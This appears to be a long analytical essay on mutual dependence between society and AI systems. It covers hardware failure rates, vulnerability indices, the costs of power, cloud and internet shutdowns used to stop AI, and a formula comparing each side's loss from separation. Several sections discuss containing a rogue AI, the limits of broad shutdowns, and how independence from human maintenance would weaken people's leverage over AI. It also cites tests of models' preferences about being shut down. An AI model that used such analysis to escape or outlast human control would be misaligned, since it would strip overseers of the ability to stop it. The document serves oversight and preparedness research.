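A cluster that is losing servers can still answer users' questions, though fewer of them, but a training job may stop altogether. Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares, so a fourth permanent failure would leave too few for a job that needs all 60. At IBM's rates, the fourth failure would come after between about six weeks and three months. Engineers could then restart the job on fewer servers and train more slowly.

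The decline would be much steeper if resets stopped too. The second-hand cluster had 58 incidents in a year on 16 servers. If each incident had disabled a server until someone intervened, half the servers would have been down within about ten weeks.

Claims about how long AI chips last vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an estimate of one to three years from an unnamed Alphabet specialist whose identity the site could not verify. The blogger Goedecke cites evidence for longer lives, including Google's claim that some of its own AI chips are still fully used after eight years and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said GPUs shipped six years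 earlier were still running at full utilisation, though Nvidia has an interest in buyers believing that.

The favourable examples show that some chips survive for years where technicians replace whatever fails around them. They don't show what share survived, or how long a neglected data centre would last. Companies also retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, so a short service life in company accounts needn't mean the hardware wears out quickly. A society that couldn't get new chips would presumably use its old ones for longer.

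### Why one missing input can stop everything

AI systems need both chips and electricity, and more of one can't make up for having none of the other. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production around this kind of dependence and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His theory multiplies the quality of each task by the quality of the others rather than adds them. If a data centre needs five inputs and each is independently available 99 percent of the time, all five are available at once about 95 percent of the time. If one is missing completely, output is zero, however plentiful the others are.

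Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, used the theory to build an index for the companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. They gave each of five inputs a vulnerability score V between 0 and 1, and a weight a for its importance. The index is

1 − (1−V₁)^a₁ × (1−V₂)^a₂ × … × (1−V₅)^a₅

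where 0 means no vulnerability and 1 means the maximum.

| Input | Vulnerability score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.30 |
| Computing | 0.854 | 0.40 |
| Talent | 0.537 | 0.10 |
| Capital | 0.525 | 0.15 |
| Data | 0.293 | 0.05 |

Pirrone and colleagues report an index of 0.82, which they call extreme, or 0.55 with equal weights. Applying the formula to their published scores instead gives 0.81 with their weights and 0.59 with equal weights. Because the index changes this much with the weights, the choice of weights needs good reasons. A language model suggested the weights under human supervision, and Pirrone and colleagues consider them preliminary.

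The computing score has the firmest basis. Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for making advanced chips, and Nvidia has 86 percent of the market for AI chips. Like the figures for American bauxite imports in Keohane and Nye's example, these shares alone don't show what replacement would cost. Pirrone and colleagues supply some of this information, reporting that a new chip factory costs more than $20 billion and takes three to five years to build. Even buyers of existing products waited more than 6 to 12 months during recent shortages, according to Cao and colleagues.

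The energy score is much weaker. The method gives the maximum value whenever AI's energy use grows faster than world energy production, and AI's use was growing by 15 percent a year while world production grew by 4 percent. An industry that used hardly any electricity would get the same value if its use grew by 15 percent a year. When Pirrone and colleagues leave out the two measurements they trust least, the energy score and the index both rise to 1. Taken literally, a value of 1 means the industry can't produce anything, yet the six developers in the study had all released leading models within the previous three months. The rise to 1 is better read as evidence that the energy score is badly scaled, although Pirrone and colleagues think it strengthens their conclusion.

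Their formula also allows more substitution between inputs than their argument does. Because the weights are exponents that add up to 1, the elasticity of substitution is 1. With 60 percent of the usual chips and everything else at full strength, the formula gives about 82 percent of normal output. In a real data centre, surplus electricity can't replace the missing chips, so output would fall to roughly 60 percent. A rule that sets output by the scarcest input, as in Elliott and Jackson's short-run model, fits better.

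The index is about producing new models, so it is only a partial guide to disconnection. A finished model can keep running next week without elite researchers or fresh training data, but it needs cooling and network links, which the index does not score separately.

### Interruption, lost capacity and deletion

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A running model's GPUs hold a working copy of the weights in memory, and that copy disappears when the power fails. The copy on disk normally survives, so operators can reload it and restart the model. An agent may lose its place in a half-finished task, and a training job loses any progress since its last save, but the saved weights are unchanged.

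Restarting is fairly quick when the building still has power and staff. Kim and colleagues measured a restart time of 88 seconds for a training job on 64 GPUs that kept its saved copy in memory and had replacement servers ready. Starting the replacement servers took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took the other 53. In Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it. Restarting after a site-wide blackout would probably take longer, because engineers would first have to restore power, cooling and the network.

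AI systems suffer a lasting loss of capacity when chips or other equipment fail and nobody replaces them. The model's weights are still intact, but the remaining machines can run fewer copies of it. A model too large for one server needs several working servers, so it stops when too few are left, even if some chips still work.

Restoring power or replacing parts cannot reverse a deletion. If someone erased every stored copy of a model, its developer would have to train it again. The 54 days in Meta's report covered only part of the training of the largest Llama 3 model, so repeating all of it on the same hardware would take longer, even if all the data and software had survived. The new model would probably differ somewhat from the old one. A power cut does not normally erase anything, but disks eventually fail, so a model could still be lost if its site stayed abandoned for long enough and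 no other copy existed.

A model can be extremely sensitive to a power cut and still recover quickly. Suppose the power is off for six hours and restarting the model takes two more. The model does no work for those eight hours, which is the largest possible loss for that period, and then works as it did before. A hospital that used the model might lose only 20 percent of its output over the same eight hours but spend the following week clearing the backlog.

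The model's recovery time is the time people take to restore the missing power, chips or maintenance, plus the minutes or hours needed to restart. Restoration has no technical time limit, because it depends on whether people decide to reconnect the supply and how much they have to repair. A model that can do nothing for itself may still have low vulnerability if its operators want it back. If they don't, its loss continues indefinitely, however good its hardware is.

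### Work that still needs people

AI already does some of the maintenance on the machines it runs on. Wen and colleagues describe a system that Google has used for six months on more than 50 clusters. When a machine fails its tests, the system examines the results, identifies the faulty part and prescribes a repair. A technician makes the repair and the machine repeats the tests. If several attempts fail, expert technicians take over. The system cut downtime by 18.3 percent on machines with GPUs and by 16.1 percent on those with Google's own AI chips.

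In 2026, people still did the physical repairs at one of the companies best placed to automate maintenance, and they supplied much of the knowledge used in diagnosis. Experts label examples of faults by hand for each type of machine, which takes many months. A robot that could change parts would reduce the need for technicians on site, but it would have to handle the wide variety of parts and cables in each machine, and it would need maintenance too.

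Even with excellent automation, a repair may have to wait for an outside company. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 AI chips where automation cut the average time to return a failed server to service from about 56 hours to 5. That calculation assumes replacement hardware is available immediately. In practice, the repair time depended mainly on when the company servicing the chips could do the work.

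Some diagnosis is also still difficult to automate. In Meta's later training job, faulty calculations caused 37 interruptions, in some cases without any error message. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In Lablup's case, five organisations had to combine their monitoring data to explain a storage problem that appeared with 60 servers but not with two to four. This work consists mostly of reading data, so AI could take over more of it without robots. That makes it a less secure source of human leverage than replacing cables.

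Most of the human work takes place outside the data centre. People operate power stations, repair power lines and deliver generator fuel. Others build and maintain chip factories and their machines, and make the chemicals the factories need. Pirrone and colleagues add that expanding the power grid requires government coordination, permits and years of construction. Cotra's estimate of tens of millions of people includes this wider workforce.

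If all those people stopped working at the same time, data centres could keep running until the power grid failed and their generators ran out of fuel. AI independence, the share of productive capacity that would remain without people, might therefore be nearly 100 percent for the first hour but close to zero after a year.

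## The added cost when power or networks are cut to stop AI

AI systems share power, cloud computing and networks with almost everyone else, so society's loss from a disconnection depends on the method used. The added cost of a method is the total loss it causes minus the loss from stopping only the AI.

Cutting power or networks to stop AI can also remove the fallbacks people would use without it. A bank that loses only its AI can return to its old screening rules, but if its cloud service stops too, it may have nothing to run those rules on. In other cases, the wider outage makes the loss of AI matter less. A hospital without power can't take scans, so losing the software that sorts them adds little harm. Adding separate estimates for lost AI and for lost power or networks could therefore give a total that is too low for the bank and too high for the hospital.

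### From one model to a whole region's power

| Method, from narrowest to broadest | What else stops |
|---|---|
| Suspend one model | Very little, if customers can switch to another model |
| Suspend all models of a class | Products with such a model built in |
| Close AI data centres | Harmless models and scientific computing in the same buildings |
| Close general cloud regions | Websites, payroll systems and access to stored records |
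| Cut internet access | Online payments, messaging and remote control of equipment |
| Cut regional power | Lighting, refrigeration, electric trains and water pumps |

This order applies when the methods cover similar areas for similar lengths of time. An hour without power in one town would do less damage than a week without internet access across a whole country, so an estimate needs an area and a duration as well as a method.

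A method that disrupts more services isn't necessarily better at stopping AI. A model can keep running without the internet, and a data centre's backup power can outlast a cut that leaves its neighbours without electricity.

Even narrow measures can stop more than intended. The US order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, but American customers lost access too because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on resilience to AI accidents, points out that many firms may run AI tools in the same data centre, and that operators would struggle to identify one tenant's misbehaving system. An operator who can't find it has to leave it running or shut down every tenant.

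Governments could also halt only some AI activities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between restricting training and restricting inference (running trained models). Halting only training would barely disrupt hospitals and banks at first, because the models they use would keep working. But it would be much less useful if the dangerous model already existed.

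### What computer and cloud failures have cost

In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and left them unable to restart. Jackson puts the cost at more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide, but gives no calculation, so the figures are best treated as rough. Technicians had to repair the computers by hand, so some of the cost came from restoring the machines rather than from the first hours without them. A shutdown that someone can reverse with a switch should cost less than one that requires a visit to every machine.

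The Amazon Web Services (AWS) failure on 20 October 2025 is closer to shutting down a cloud region. The system that translates names into network addresses stopped responding in AWS's northern Virginia region, so components there couldn't look up one another's addresses. According to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage could cost US businesses up to £560m*, the worst phase lasted about two hours and 36 minutes and affected most customers in the region. A second phase lasted about seven and a half hours and affected customers more unevenly.

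Parametrix, which monitors the availability of more than 7,000 online services, estimated in *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) that American companies lost between $500 million and $650 million in the outage. CIR Magazine describes this as lost revenue and disruption. A customer's loss depended on which of the region's data centres it used, how much it relied on AWS to add computing capacity automatically, and whether the failure came at its busiest time.

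CyberCube (2025), which analyses cyber risk for insurers, made a preliminary estimate that the Amazon cloud outage would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, and expected the result to fall towards the lower end. Insurers' losses can be much smaller than their customers' losses. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* explains that policies usually impose a waiting period before they cover an interruption at a supplier. A firm with an eight-hour waiting period would have borne the whole cost of the outage's worst phase itself.

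Some of the larger figures are hard to believe. CU Boulder (2025) mentioned expert estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars. The whole world produces about $320 billion a day, so a loss of $200 billion would mean that well over half of all economic activity had stopped for a day. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* cites an estimate by the design agency Tenscope that Amazon alone lost $72.8 million an hour. Over a year, that rate comes to $638 billion, which was Amazon's entire revenue in 2024, so Tenscope seems to have assumed that all of Amazon's sales, including online shopping, stopped during the outage.

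The Parametrix estimate is the most useful of these for a short closure of one cloud region, but a deliberate closure could cost much more. AWS was trying to restore its service, and customers could expect to get their data back. If a government closed the region indefinitely, firms would have to move their systems elsewhere, and some might be unable to retrieve the data they needed for the move.

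### When governments turn off the internet

Egypt's government cut off internet access for five days in early 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that this cost the economy at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. It based this figure on the revenue that telecommunications and internet companies lost.

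Like estimating the importance of AI from AI companies' sales, this method leaves out losses to businesses that depend on the service. The OECD acknowledged that it excluded losses such as those of tour operators who couldn't take bookings and call centres that couldn't serve foreign clients. Comparing Egypt's total output before and during the shutdown would have mixed in the effects of the uprising itself, which closed banks and kept people away from work. Lost telecommunications revenue gives a minimum cost that is fairly easy to attribute to the shutdown. A similar shutdown today would probably cost far more, because many more payments, deliveries and public services rely on the internet.

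### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The electricity system of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and sixty million people lost power (Rouco Rodríguez, 2025). Supply returned gradually during the rest of the day. Estimates of the cost to Spain range from about €400 million to €4.5 billion, mainly because they count different things.

The lowest estimate comes from the Spanish bank CaixaBank, which analysed card transactions, online payments and cash withdrawals. According to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025), household spending was 34 percent below normal on the day of the blackout. People made up some of the shortfall over the next few days, so the net loss was about 15 percent of a normal day's spending. CaixaBank Research assumed that the other parts of GDP, such as investment and exports, were unaffected, and concluded that the blackout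 took 0.02 percentage points off annual growth.

*Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (Catalan News, 2025) reports that the Spanish government's preliminary estimate of the blackout's losses was at most €800 million, about half of it from lower consumer spending. Spain's main business lobby, CEOE, estimated €1.6 billion, or 0.1 percent of GDP. Reuters (2025) adds that CEOE expected oil refineries to need a week or more to resume full operation, and that the blackout had damaged some industrial ovens. Payments data from a few days would miss most of that damage. Company invoices might capture more of it, and the Spanish tax agency, Agencia Tributaria, has used daily invoice data to estimate the blackout's effects.

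The Olive Press (2025) reported the highest figure, €4.5 billion, which is what Spain produces in a day. That is probably too high for lost output, because the blackout began after midday, when many people had already done half a day's work, and they could catch up on some of the rest later. None of these estimates includes a cost for the hours people spent trapped in lifts or stranded at railway stations.

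### The value of lost load

Economists compare power cuts of different sizes using the value of lost load, the cost to users of each unit of electricity they don't receive. This value is usually far higher than the price of electricity, for the same reason that AI can be worth more to users than they pay for it.

A widely used estimate of what power cuts cost in Britain comes from the consultancy London Economics. In 2013 it asked households and small firms to choose between hypothetical one-hour power cuts with different amounts of compensation. From their answers it calculated an average cost of £16,940 per megawatt-hour of lost supply for a peak hour on a winter weekday, roughly a hundred times what households then paid for electricity.

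Suppose officials want to stop a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, but the only switch they control serves a region that uses 1,000 megawatts. If they turn off the region for eight hours, the other users go without 900 × 8 = 7,200 megawatt-hours, which costs them about £122 million at the British value. The data centre might run on its generators the whole time. If the generators last 24 hours, the other users lose about £366 million before it runs out of power.

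The Iberian blackout allows a rough check on the British figure. The Olive Press reports that the 15 gigawatts of generation lost at the start were about 60 percent of Spain's demand, so total demand was about 25 gigawatts. If users lost that supply for eight hours on average, 200,000 megawatt-hours went undelivered. Dividing each estimate of Spain's economic loss by this amount gives an implied value of lost load.

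| Estimate of Spain's loss | Total | Implied cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CaixaBank Research | €0.4 billion | €2,000 |
| Spanish government, upper limit | €0.8 billion | €4,000 |
| CEOE | €1.6 billion | €8,000 |
| A whole day's GDP | €4.5 billion | €22,500 |

The British value is about €20,000 at 2025 exchange rates, two and a half times the figure implied by CEOE's estimate and ten times the figure implied by CaixaBank's. Part of the gap is because a survey can count discomfort and wasted time, which GDP leaves out. British respondents were also thinking of a winter evening, when they would need light and heating, whereas the blackout began on a spring afternoon.

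Multiplying either figure by the number of hours in a long power cut would give an unreliable estimate. The British value would overstate the cost of hours when most people are asleep. But a second or third day without power could be much worse than the first, once food has spoiled and hospitals are short of generator fuel. The £366 million figure above illustrates how quickly the added cost can grow and is not a forecast for a particular region.

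### Broad shutdowns as a last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He examines measures the United States might take alone and at short notice, including a global internet shutdown and nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and concludes that neither is likely to be reliable. An internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services, and it probably wouldn't cut off the AI completely because the internet has so many alternative routes. It would also only contain the system, and people would still have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

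Vermeer argues that damaging electronics on this scale would make sense only if it reduced the AI's ability to threaten people by more than it reduced people's ability to respond. If the AI could recover from stored copies while power and communications stayed down, people would have disabled the equipment they needed to fight it. In Keohane and Nye's terms, people would have to be less vulnerable than the AI after the attack, however much damage it did to the AI on the first day.

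He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that needs lengthy international coordination, so his pessimism doesn't apply to them. He expects narrower responses to be better when officials can identify specific targets. He also calls the analysis preliminary and argues that planning with other countries before a crisis could make more options available.

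Participants in RAND's crisis exercises also preferred narrower measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which people played senior American officials responding to a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. In every session, participants questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown of cyber-physical systems, such as robots and the computers that control water supplies. They wanted to know which ones they could turn off individually. They expected their emergency measures to have large social and economic effects, but didn't know what those effects would be.

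Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercises can't show whether a shutdown would work, but they do show that decision-makers in a crisis may lack a usable estimate of its cost. An official who doesn't know whether turning off a network will cost £10 million or £10 billion can't sensibly compare that cost with the danger from the AI.

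### Cutting off only the AI

Two countries could use AI in the same way and still face very different losses from disconnecting it. Suppose one can shut down a dangerous system in a data centre for £10 million in lost AI services, while the other has to cut a region's power until the backup generators run out of fuel, at a cost of £400 million. The second country is more vulnerable, even though its hospitals and banks rely on AI no more than the first country's. It could reduce its vulnerability without giving up any AI services by installing separate switches for its data centres.

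Jackson recommends that data centres develop the ability to map what each tenant is running and respond selectively, because an operator could then contain an incident with less disruption than turning off the whole building. A data centre with its own power plant could be shut down without affecting its neighbours' supply. But officials would need access to the plant, because cutting the region's power wouldn't stop the data centre.

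The main objection to a selective cut is that it may be incomplete. Officials might shut down one copy of a model while others keep running, or misjudge which computer systems the model has entered. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. The system may also have spread further by the time a narrow cut has failed.

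A simple calculation shows when this risk would justify starting with the broad cut. Let S be the cost of the selective cut, B the cost of the broad one, p the chance that the selective cut works, and D the extra harm from delay if it doesn't. If officials try the selective cut first and use the broad one only if it fails, their expected cost is

S + (1 − p)(B + D)

compared with B for using the broad cut at once. With S at £10 million and B at £400 million, and no harm from delay, the selective cut is worth trying first if it has more than a 2.5 percent chance of success. If it has an even chance, officials should still try it first unless they expect the delay to cause more than £380 million of harm. For an ordinary malfunction, that would be a lot. For a system that could kill thousands of people, it would be very little, and the broad cut could be the cheaper choice.

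That result depends on the broad cut working, which Vermeer's analysis gives reason to doubt. If copies of the model are running outside the region, officials could spend £400 million on turning off the region's power without stopping those copies.

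## Comparing the two losses on one scale

Money can measure much of what people lose in a disconnection, but no market sets a price on what an AI system loses. Even society's losses can't all be measured in one unit. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists found fewer cancers without AI. Missing those cancers would hardly change a country's output, but it would matter a great deal to the women who had them. A count of deaths would leave out a week of delayed payments at a bank.

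Baldwin doubted that collecting more facts would solve this kind of problem. Economists can add up the costs of losing oil and losing machinery in money, but political, psychological and cultural losses have no agreed unit. He therefore thought it a mistake to look for one net figure for a country's dependence, and advised asking who depends on whom for what. Making the comparison for AI also requires first deciding what a system can lose.

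### What an AI system's loss could mean

When Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic probably kept most of its revenue. The AI's loss was therefore probably small if measured by its owner's loss, but total if measured by lost service, because Fable answered no requests during those 18 days.

The loss could also mean lost progress towards goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) infers an AI population's goals from what its members reliably do, without making claims about their inner states. If Fable acted as if it wanted users' tasks done, it lost little, because Opus did much of that work. If it acted as if it wanted to keep running, the suspension stopped all progress for 18 days.

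Researchers can test which description fits better, but the answer may not be stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests models' preferences over outcomes that range from saving 100 cats to being shut down and replaced, and reports that these preferences change with the deployment setting. The same shutdown could then count as a larger loss for a model working as a coding assistant than for an identical copy working as a tutor.

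| Meaning of the AI's loss | Fable's loss over 18 days | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's revenue | Probably small | Anthropic's shareholders and staff |
| Service | All of it | Users, to the extent that Opus was worse |
| Progress towards goals | Anything from very little to all of it | The AI system, if it can bear a loss at all |

Shutting a system down might also be bad for the system itself. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which add memory and planning to a language model, have wellbeing even if they are not conscious. On one theory it considers, wellbeing consists of satisfied desires, so a cut-off harms an agent if it leaves the agent's desires unsatisfied.

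Measuring such harm is at an early stage. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares models' stated preferences with their behaviour in tests, and points out that measuring welfare is complex even in humans. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a "pain direction" in 25 models. This is a pattern of internal activity that responds to harm aimed at the model, such as repeated rejection of its work. Even if results like these hold up, they give no way to calculate how much of that activity would equal one missed cancer.

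### Counting the owner's loss once

Suppose a bank pays an AI company $10 million a year for a service worth $15 million to it, compared with the best alternative. The company spends $6 million of that revenue on electricity, chips and staff. If the service disappears, the bank loses the $15 million benefit but keeps the $10 million fee, so it is $5 million worse off. The company loses $10 million of revenue and avoids $6 million of costs, so it is $4 million worse off. Society's total loss is $9 million if the staff and equipment are put to equally valuable use elsewhere, or $15 million if they stay idle.

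Adding the company's revenue to the value of the bank's lost service would give $25 million, which is far too high because the $10 million in revenue is a payment from one part of society to another. Counting the company's loss in society's total and again as the AI's loss would be just as wrong. That error is easy to make with national accounts, because GDP already includes what AI companies produce.

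Mohseni writes that if AI is only a tool, the second party is the people who control it. An analyst could then compare an AI company's owners with everyone else, but would have to take the owners' income out of society's total. An Australian government weighing a break with an American developer could leave the developer's profits out of Australia's total, except for any that go to Australian shareholders.

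Double counting can also occur when an AI system cares about people. In Mohseni's model, the AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own goal output and the human payoff, and the weight on the human payoff is called alignment. At an alignment of 1, the AI's loss is the same as society's loss, so including both counts it twice. Intermediate values mean little on their own because they depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. For example, measuring the AI's goal output in units a hundredth of the size changes an alignment of 0.5 to 0.99, even though the AI's preferences stay the same.

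### Each side's loss as a share of its own future

One workable approach avoids converting the AI's loss into money by comparing each side with what it would have had:

L = ∫ e^(−rt)·[V(t) − W(t)] dt ÷ ∫ e^(−rt)·V(t) dt

- L is the share of its future value that a side loses.
- t is the time since the separation, in years.
- V(t) is what the side would have had at that time if the two had stayed connected.
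- W(t) is what it has after the separation.
- r is the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts the later it arrives.
- e is a constant, about 2.718, and each ∫ … dt adds up the values from the moment of separation onwards, without end.

For society, V and W can be output. For the AI side, we use productive capacity here, meaning how much work its systems can do, whoever benefits. The owners' income and the users' benefits then count as society's. A side may be better off after a break, in which case L is negative and Baldwin would not call that side dependent.

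At a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit ten years away counts for 74 percent of the same benefit today. Losing everything for one year and then fully recovering it reduces future value by about 3 percent, so a result that looks tiny can represent a serious loss.

If V stays constant and society's output falls by a share a, with the shortfall then shrinking at a rate of k per year, the formula simplifies to

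L = a·r/(r + k)

An AI population cut off for good loses 1 − θ, where θ is Mohseni's symbol for its AI independence, written as a fraction.

### Two illustrations

The inputs below are invented to show how the measure works and are not forecasts. Both illustrations use a discount rate of 3 percent.

In the light-reliance illustration, society immediately loses 3 percent of its output. The shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1 per year, so after a year it is about 1.1 percent. Society loses 0.03 × 0.03/1.03, or about 0.09 percent, of its future value, which is equivalent to losing all output for about 11 days. The AI population can't run without people, so θ is 0 and it loses everything.

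In the heavy-reliance illustration, society initially loses 30 percent of its output and the shortfall shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per year, so output is still down 11 percent after a decade. Society loses 0.3 × 0.03/0.13, or about 6.9 percent, of its future value, which is equivalent to losing all output for almost two and a half years. The AI population is 95 percent independent and loses 5 percent, so society now loses more.

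The illustrations differ in three assumptions. The table shows how independent the AI would have to be before society lost more than the AI did, for each combination of society's initial loss and speed of recovery.

| Initial fall in output | Rate of recovery per year | Society's loss | Society loses more if AI independence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0.09% | 99.91% |
| 3% | 0.1 | 0.69% | 99.31% |
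| 30% | 1 | 0.87% | 99.13% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 6.9% | 93.1% |

Whether society loses more than the AI depends mainly on how well the AI can run without people. An AI that can't run without them loses everything, which is far more than society loses in any row of the table. But even when the AI is 95 percent independent, society loses more only in the last row, where it also has a large initial fall and recovers slowly.

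The reversal also depends on the discount rate. At 2 percent, society's loss in the heavy-reliance illustration is 5 percent, the same as the AI's, and at 1 percent it is 2.7 percent. A lower rate gives more weight to the distant future, when society has recovered but the AI is still missing a twentieth of its capacity. Economic growth has the same effect as a lower rate. If output would have grown by 2 percent a year, and society's shortfall is a share of that growing total, a 3 percent discount rate works like a 1 percent rate in the formula. The AI then loses more in both illustrations.

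### How hard it would be to reach 95 percent

An AI population that does 95 percent of its own upkeep could still have independence close to zero, because one missing task can stop production, as in Kremer's O-ring theory. In a debate with Cotra, Lee points out that robots may do 99 percent of many jobs and still need a person on site for the rest. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be at that mine.

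Independence also has to last. Suppose an AI population kept 95 percent of its capacity on the first day, but 9 percent of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it would lose about 77 percent of its future value, compared with 5 percent if its capacity stayed at the first-day level.

On the other hand, the heavy-reliance illustration assumes that society recovers but the AI never does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI and robots could eventually make their own parts, factories, power plants and chips, although people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. If a separated AI population closed its 5 percent gap at the same rate as society recovered, it would lose only about 1.2 percent.

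The AI population might even gain from separating, because 1 − θ ignores the resources it uses to support people while the two are connected. If keeping people healthy, trained and willing to help took 5 percent of its resources, an AI population with 95 percent independence would lose nothing by separating.

### Losses that never fade

Both illustrations assume that society eventually recovers completely, which is a strong assumption for a permanent separation because AI may do some things that nothing else can do as well or as cheaply. If society stays 2 percent below where it would have been, its loss in the light-reliance illustration rises from 0.09 percent to just over 2 percent. This permanent shortfall is part of what Keohane and Nye call vulnerability, and here it is many times larger than the loss from the initial shock.

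The gap could also widen every year if AI would have raised economic growth for decades, in which case V(t) should include that growth. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy should therefore expect society to lose far more from permanent separation than it does in the illustrations, even if an AI outage today would do little harm.

Rapid growth can make L undefined. If an AI population's capacity would have doubled every year forever, its future value would grow much faster than a 3 percent discount rate reduces it, and both sums would be infinite. An analyst would have to stop counting at some date or assume that growth eventually slows, and the choice of date could change the result.

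### Subsistence and averages

Measuring a loss as a share of output understates the harm when output falls below what people need to live. Three months without food is only 2.5 percent of ten years' meals, but it is fatal. Giving extra weight to losses near subsistence would help, but the size of the weight is a moral judgement. It is simpler to report separately how many people would fall below subsistence and for how long.

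AI systems have no exact counterpart to starvation. A model that produces nothing for three months can resume work if its stored weights survive, so temporarily losing all capacity can be much less serious for an AI than for a person. Erasing every copy of the weights is closer to death, but a measure of capacity would barely change if another model took over the same chips.

Totals and averages can also hide severe losses. If a country with 0.1 percent of world output lost half of its production, world output would fall by only 0.05 percent. Similarly, national output might barely change if a hospital collapsed. Mohseni describes how a small group could control what AI depends on and do well, while most people do badly. People could then be better off on average than before AI, even though most were worse off. The comparison should therefore show results for hospitals, poor countries and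 other exposed groups beside the total.

Averaging across AI systems can also hide individual losses. When one company's models fail and customers move to a rival, AI systems as a whole may lose very little. An analyst therefore has to specify whether the comparison is with one model, one company's models or all AI systems.

### How much an AI system discounts the future

People can debate the right discount rate for society, but nobody knows what rate to use for AI systems, or whether a single rate makes sense. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve, on which the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer, fitted GPT-4o's answers much better than the constant rate in the formula.

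Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a questionnaire designed for people, with choices between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. The discount parameter, which is not an annual rate, was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for models. If delays are in days, as is usual with this questionnaire, people value a sum due in a year at about 17 percent of its face value and models at 35 percent or more. For comparison, a 3 percent annual rate gives 97 percent.

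The models' patience also changed with the task. Reasoning step by step made one model more impatient and a larger one more patient. In a separate test, the small model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely chose a payment due in ten years about half the time, even when the prompt set a deadline of one to five years. Leading commercial models almost always avoided this mistake. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including some that reason before answering, made choices that appeared inconsistent with standard discounting.

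It is also unclear whose patience such tests measure. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model was asked how it had chosen between sums of money. It answered that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated how people usually choose. That explanation may not be accurate, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating the model's choices as a measure of its own discount rate.

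This uncertainty doesn't affect the AI's loss in the two illustrations, because an AI population that permanently loses a fixed share of its capacity loses the same share of its future value at any discount rate. It matters a great deal for temporary losses. An AI population that can do nothing for T years and then recovers fully loses 1 − e^(−rT) of its future value, where r is the discount rate. For one month, that is 0.25 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent but 22 percent at 300 percent.

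### Hours, a month or for ever

At a 3 percent discount rate, a provider's models lose about 0.001 percent of their future value in a three-hour outage, even if they stop completely. Users lose a smaller share of theirs because most of what they do doesn't need that provider, and many can switch to another. The provider might lose some revenue. Anthropic took in about $23 million every three hours in the third quarter of 2026, though many subscribers pay by the month whether or not the service fails.

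If every frontier model, the most capable class of AI, disappeared for a month, those models would lose 0.25 percent of their future value. If world output were 3 percent lower during that month and then recovered at once, society would lose about 0.0075 percent of its future value, one thirty-third of the models' percentage loss. But society's loss would be about $295 billion, roughly 33 times the combined monthly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two ratios match by coincidence. Some patients whose cancers went unnoticed during the month might also never recover.

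Lasting damage could also make society's share larger. The share would exceed 0.25 percent if output fell by about 9 percent and, after the models came back, the shortfall shrank at a rate of 1 per year. That seems unlikely at present levels of reliance, especially since older and smaller models would remain available.

Permanent separation from today's AI is easier to judge. Without people to supply power, parts and repairs, the AI's capacity would fall close to zero within a year, so it would lose nearly all of its future value. Society could lose more only if it also lost nearly everything.

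An AI population that fully maintained its own supply would lose little or nothing, so society would lose more if it lost anything at all. If the AI population were slightly less independent, the answer would depend on how much society relied on it and how fast society recovered. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few tasks in the AI supply chain and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. During that period, analysts might not be able to tell which side would lose more.

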